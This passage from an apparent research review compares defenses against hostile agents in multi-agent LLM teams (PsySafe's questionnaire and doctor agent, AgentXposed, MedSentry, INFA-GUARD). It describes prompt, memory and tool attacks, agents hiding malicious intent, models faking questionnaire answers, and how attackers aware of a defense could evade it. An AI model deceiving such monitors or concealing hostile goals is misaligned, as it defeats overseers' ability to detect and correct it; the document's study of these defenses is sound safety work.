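$M_1$ is the average score in the $n_1$ dangerous cases, $M_0$ is the average in the $n_0$ safe ones, $n$ is the total number of cases, and $s$ is the standard deviation of all the scores. A result of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The result was 0.41, which is statistically significant.

The score accounts for about 17% of the variation in behavior, which is the square of the correlation. If half the cases were dangerous and the scores in each half followed bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen dangerous case would have a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score is therefore useful as a warning sign but unreliable as the only check on an agent.

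The correlation of 0.41 may overstate how well the score tracks dangerous behavior. The attack raises both the score and the danger, so mixing attacked and unattacked agents would produce a correlation even if the score did not distinguish more dangerous attacked agents from less dangerous ones. Zhang and colleagues do not say which conditions they combined. The relationship also varied by framework. Scores for safe and dangerous behavior differed clearly in AutoGPT but overlapped a lot in Camel and MetaGPT.

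Some of the study's results go against the correlation. The first four rows below come from the full collection of tasks and the last two from the subset.

| Agents and tasks | Mean score | Process danger | Joint danger, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, dangerous tasks, no attack | 31.1 | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| AutoGen, dangerous tasks, attack through the user's message | 32.1 | 76.9% | 25.5% |
| MetaGPT, safe tasks, no attack | 33.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
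| MetaGPT, safe tasks, attack through the user's message | 60.1 | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| AutoGen with GPT-3.5 Turbo, dangerous tasks, full attack | 83.3 | 98.4% | 38.4% |
| AutoGen with GPT-4 Turbo, dangerous tasks, full attack | 99.6 | 30.8% | 3.1% |

In AutoGen, an attack through the user's message more than doubled process danger but changed the average questionnaire score by only one point. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging clean agents would also miss these agents. In MetaGPT, the attack nearly doubled the agents' scores but hardly changed their behavior.

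GPT-4 Turbo scored about 99 out of 108 on both kinds of task, yet both agents misbehaved together on at most 3.1% of tasks in any round. At least one agent misbehaved on 83.3% of the safe tasks, but GPT-3.5 Turbo had a better score and behaved worse on every measure. Perhaps GPT-4 Turbo played the hostile character more readily when answering the questionnaire than when the character had to do something harmful.

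The study ran the same attack on ten models. The correlation between average score and process danger is about 0.5 on safe tasks and about −0.1 on dangerous tasks, where nine of the models have scores. Both figures are very uncertain with so few models, but they give little reason to use the score to compare models.

The questionnaire score may mostly reflect what is in the system prompt. When the researchers attacked only the system prompts, agents averaged about 82 on both kinds of task, far higher than after an attack through the user's message alone. If so, the questionnaire gives the doctor agent indirect evidence about a prompt it can already read.

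Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the psychological evaluation of agents is immature and that an agent with a safe score may still behave dangerously. They also do not know how the dark traits act on an agent, or how far an agent identifies with its assigned personality. The third limit they state is their use of a general-purpose model as judge. This also affects the correlation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo gave every verdict used in it.

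### Whether models act as they describe themselves

Later research mostly suggests that ordinary personality questionnaires are poor predictors of how models behave. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models two standard questionnaires, then tested their risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

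The researchers also told the models to adopt a personality. Models told to be agreeable rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy changed little or inconsistently. Models told to have more self-control rated themselves higher on it but took about the same risks as before.

The case for the doctor's rewriting doesn't depend on the questionnaire, because PsySafe measured behavior separately and process danger fell sharply after treatment. The separate measure matters because the doctor, too, works by changing the description of an agent's personality, and a rewritten prompt could improve the agent's answers without changing its behavior. PsySafe's hostile prompts were also much more forceful than a list of personality traits, since they told the agent to apply its character to the task.

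*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and compared broad personality questions with questions about a specific behavior, such as how carefully the model intended to play a particular card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior, excluding a test of implicit bias. For the best of the broad questions, the correlation was only about 0.07.

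The implicit bias test gave a correlation of −0.59, so models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to show more of it. The correlation also varied by model, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An operator would have to check that the questions work for the model in use.

When the researchers asked the questions in one conversation and set the task in another, the answers were still linked to some behaviors, but the link collapsed for sycophancy, which depends heavily on the immediate prompt. PsySafe's attack also works through the prompt, so a test result from one conversation may be a poor guide to behavior in the next. But giving the questionnaire in the same conversation as the task can change the behavior it is supposed to measure. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it.

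PsySafe's 12 statements are about general character. These results suggest that an operator would learn more by asking about the agent's specific job, for example whether a planner would hide a privacy flaw from the user.

But questions designed for language models can fail too. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing too often or adding unnecessary disclaimers. He compared the models' answers with 2,500 samples of their behavior. Three language models rated all the samples, and 151 people rated a subset. The human ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the language models' ratings but only 0.09 with the questionnaire answers. On caution, which people rated most consistently, the correlation with the answers was −0.14.

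Contreras found that models' self-reports of what he calls responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings and 0.18 with people's. A questionnaire checked only against a model judge could therefore look better than it is. Contreras treats this as suggestive, because 25 models are too few to rule out a simpler explanation. PsySafe's correlation of 0.41 relies on a model judge, and Zhang and colleagues don't report comparing questionnaire scores with a person's verdicts.

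These studies used a harder test than PsySafe did. They looked for differences between ordinary models or between mild variations of one model, whereas PsySafe compared clean agents with agents that had been told to be cruel and dishonest. A questionnaire that misses the subtler differences could still detect the larger one, as long as the agent answers honestly.

The questionnaire may not be reliable when an agent has a reason to hide its character. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) tested models on the same three dark traits that PsySafe measures, in situations that gave them a reason to look good or bad, including job and legal settings. The models generally shifted their answers in the expected direction. Every model's psychopathy score fell when it had a reason to look good in the job setting. PsySafe's attack did not tell agents to hide their character from the test, but an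 attacker who knew about the doctor agent could easily add that instruction.

Another approach is to look for traits in the model's internal activity. Han and colleagues describe work on "persona vectors", patterns of activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy and that researchers can strengthen or weaken while the model runs. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) applied this kind of steering to dark traits and measured the effect on both questionnaire answers and choices in short scenarios. A monitor based on such patterns wouldn't have to rely on the agent's own answers, but it would need access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model through an online service normally doesn't have.

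### Inferring traits from the conversation

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, object that PsySafe's doctor agent needs complete access to every agent's prompts. Their alternative, AgentXposed, uses only the agents' messages, their tool use and public descriptions of their roles, all of which an outsider could see.

AgentXposed first has a language model rate each agent from 1 to 10 on the six traits of HEXACO, a personality model that includes honesty and humility. The model bases its ratings on the agent's role and early messages, not on a form the agent fills in. As the agents work, the system updates the ratings and measures how far each has moved. If an agent's ratings have moved by more than one point on average, the system starts asking it follow-up questions. For example, a four-point drop in two ratings would be enough, even if the other four stayed the same.

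The follow-up questions borrow from the Reid technique, a method of police interrogation. The system writes new questions based on each answer and looks for contradictions. Its final decision depends on how far the agent's ratings have moved. This is a weakness when an agent is hostile from its first message, because there are no normal ratings to compare against. The system also compares agents with one another, which may help.

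Xie and colleagues report the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision ($P$) is the share of flagged agents that really are malicious, and recall ($R$) is the share of malicious agents that the system flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A system that flagged everyone would have perfect recall but poor precision, and the F1 score would reflect both. The maximum F1 score is 100 when precision and recall are percentages.

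AgentXposed easily found agents with PsySafe-style dark personalities, with an F1 score above 89 in teams with a central coordinator. Agents that concealed their intentions were harder to find, with scores from about 65 to 81 depending on the type of agent and the structure of the team. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 80 such agents in each condition. AgentXposed would then have caught 62 of them and wrongly flagged 12 innocent agents in the best case, and caught 45 and wrongly flagged 14 in the worst.

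Those tests used conversations that contained a malicious agent. In ordinary use, almost no team would contain one, so a much larger share of the flagged agents would be harmless.

PsySafe's agents were probably easy to detect because they openly show their hostile character. The doctor agent's results come from these agents, and an agent instructed to seem helpful would also be harder to detect with the questionnaire.

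HEXACO outperformed two other personality models, the Big Five and the Myers-Briggs types, in every test with hidden agents, usually by several points. But the comparison did not include a detector that looked for suspicious behavior without rating personality, so it does not show that personality ratings are necessary. Because AgentXposed works without access to agents' prompts, it has to wait for them to speak and cannot prevent the first dangerous reply, whereas the doctor agent might.

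### Combining a questionnaire with evidence of danger

*MedSentry* keeps the questionnaire but relies on it less, because its enforcement agent isolates a high-scoring agent only after that agent says something dangerous. Its statements are more specific to medical work than PsySafe's, with examples such as bypassing safety protocols in an emergency or creating a sense of urgency to make a difficult patient comply. An honest doctor might agree with some of them, such as leaving the final decision to the most senior expert, so requiring a second sign of danger is sensible.

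The researchers tested teams of five agents in four structures. Agents reported to a leader (centralized), talked as equals (decentralized), passed their work along a chain (layers), or wrote to a record that everyone could read (shared pool). Another language model scored each team's answers out of 90 against nine principles of medical ethics.

| Team structure | No attack | One hostile agent | Hostile agent and defense |
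|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 75.9 | 72.2 | 74.8 |
| Decentralized | 82.3 | 80.2 | 81.6 |
| Layers | 78.1 | 75.0 | 76.1 |
| Shared pool | 76.0 | 69.1 | 76.0 |

The shared pool's apparent full recovery is probably a mistake. The paper also describes the defended score as 7.4% above the attacked score and 2.4% below normal, and both percentages put the defended score at about 74.2. That would still be the largest improvement. In the shared pool, the enforcement agent deletes an isolated agent's earlier contributions and blocks new ones, which may explain why the defense helps so much there. In the layered structure, the defense recovered only about a third of the score lost to the attack.

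None of these results measures the questionnaire's own contribution. The experiments compare the whole defense with no defense, and they don't test a version that checks the agents' messages without the questionnaire. If reading the messages is enough to catch a hostile agent, the questionnaire may add nothing.

Requiring both dangerous messages and worrying questionnaire answers before isolating an agent reduces false alarms, but it could even make the defense worse, because an agent that gives reassuring answers cannot be isolated, however dangerous its messages are. The earlier test in which the hostile agent had a copy of the enforcement agent's instructions shows how much knowing how a defense works can help an attacker. A safer design might let clearly dangerous messages trigger isolation by themselves and use the questionnaire only to decide which agents to watch more closely.

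### Repairing or removing an agent

PsySafe repairs a suspect agent by rewriting its instructions, while MedSentry cuts it off from the team. Xie and colleagues tested a version of each that needs no access to prompts. The first sends the suspect agent a message, written as if from the client, that reminds it of its role and the team's goal. The second removes the agent.

They tried both removing and redirecting one kind of hidden agent. On knowledge and arithmetic questions, removal worked better, raising accuracy by around 10 percentage points in several settings. On programming tasks, removal made the team less accurate than leaving the agent in place, while redirection raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points. This is probably because programming benefits from more agents, and a redirected agent can still contribute.

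*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) independently compared redirection and removal on two models and five sets of tasks, and found neither clearly better. Redirection left fewer agents misbehaving in six of the ten comparisons and removal in four, often by small margins. Neither was reliable. With GPT-4o-mini on one set of math problems, both increased the share of agents giving bad answers, from 18.0% with no defense to 26.7% with redirection and 35.7% with removal.

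The choice between reminding a flagged agent and removing it depends partly on how often the detector is wrong. Reminding an agent that was flagged by mistake does little harm, but removing it leaves the team a member short. In PsySafe's AutoGen test, removing the planner would have left only the assistant. Removal is more attractive when the evidence is strong and another dangerous action could do serious harm.

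INFA-GUARD, a system by Zhou and colleagues, who include PsySafe's corresponding author, uses both approaches. It distinguishes agents that an attacker controls from originally harmless agents that have been misled. It replaces each attacker-controlled agent with a copy of a trusted agent and uses a language model to clean up the misled agents' replies. It detects both kinds with a neural network trained on patterns of messages, without a personality test.

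Dealing only with the attackers was not enough. In one experiment, leaving the misled agents alone raised the share of agents misbehaving after three rounds by 11 percentage points when the attack came through memory and 30 points when it came through tools. The doctor agent can also miss misled agents, because an agent misled during the conversation may have nothing wrong with its system prompt.

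With GPT-4o-mini, the full system cut the share of misbehaving agents from 67.5% to 2.1% in attacks through tools and from 38.3% to 6.1% in attacks through memory. But the network needs labelled examples for training and at least one round of conversation before it can identify misbehaving agents. The replacement also copies the trusted agent's role along with everything else, so a team could end up with two planners and no agent to check the code.

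AgentXposed tests its detector with PsySafe's attack, and MedSentry uses a similar one. Neither paper compares its defenses with the doctor agent, and Zhou and colleagues don't either, so these papers don't show how well the doctor agent would work on a newer model.
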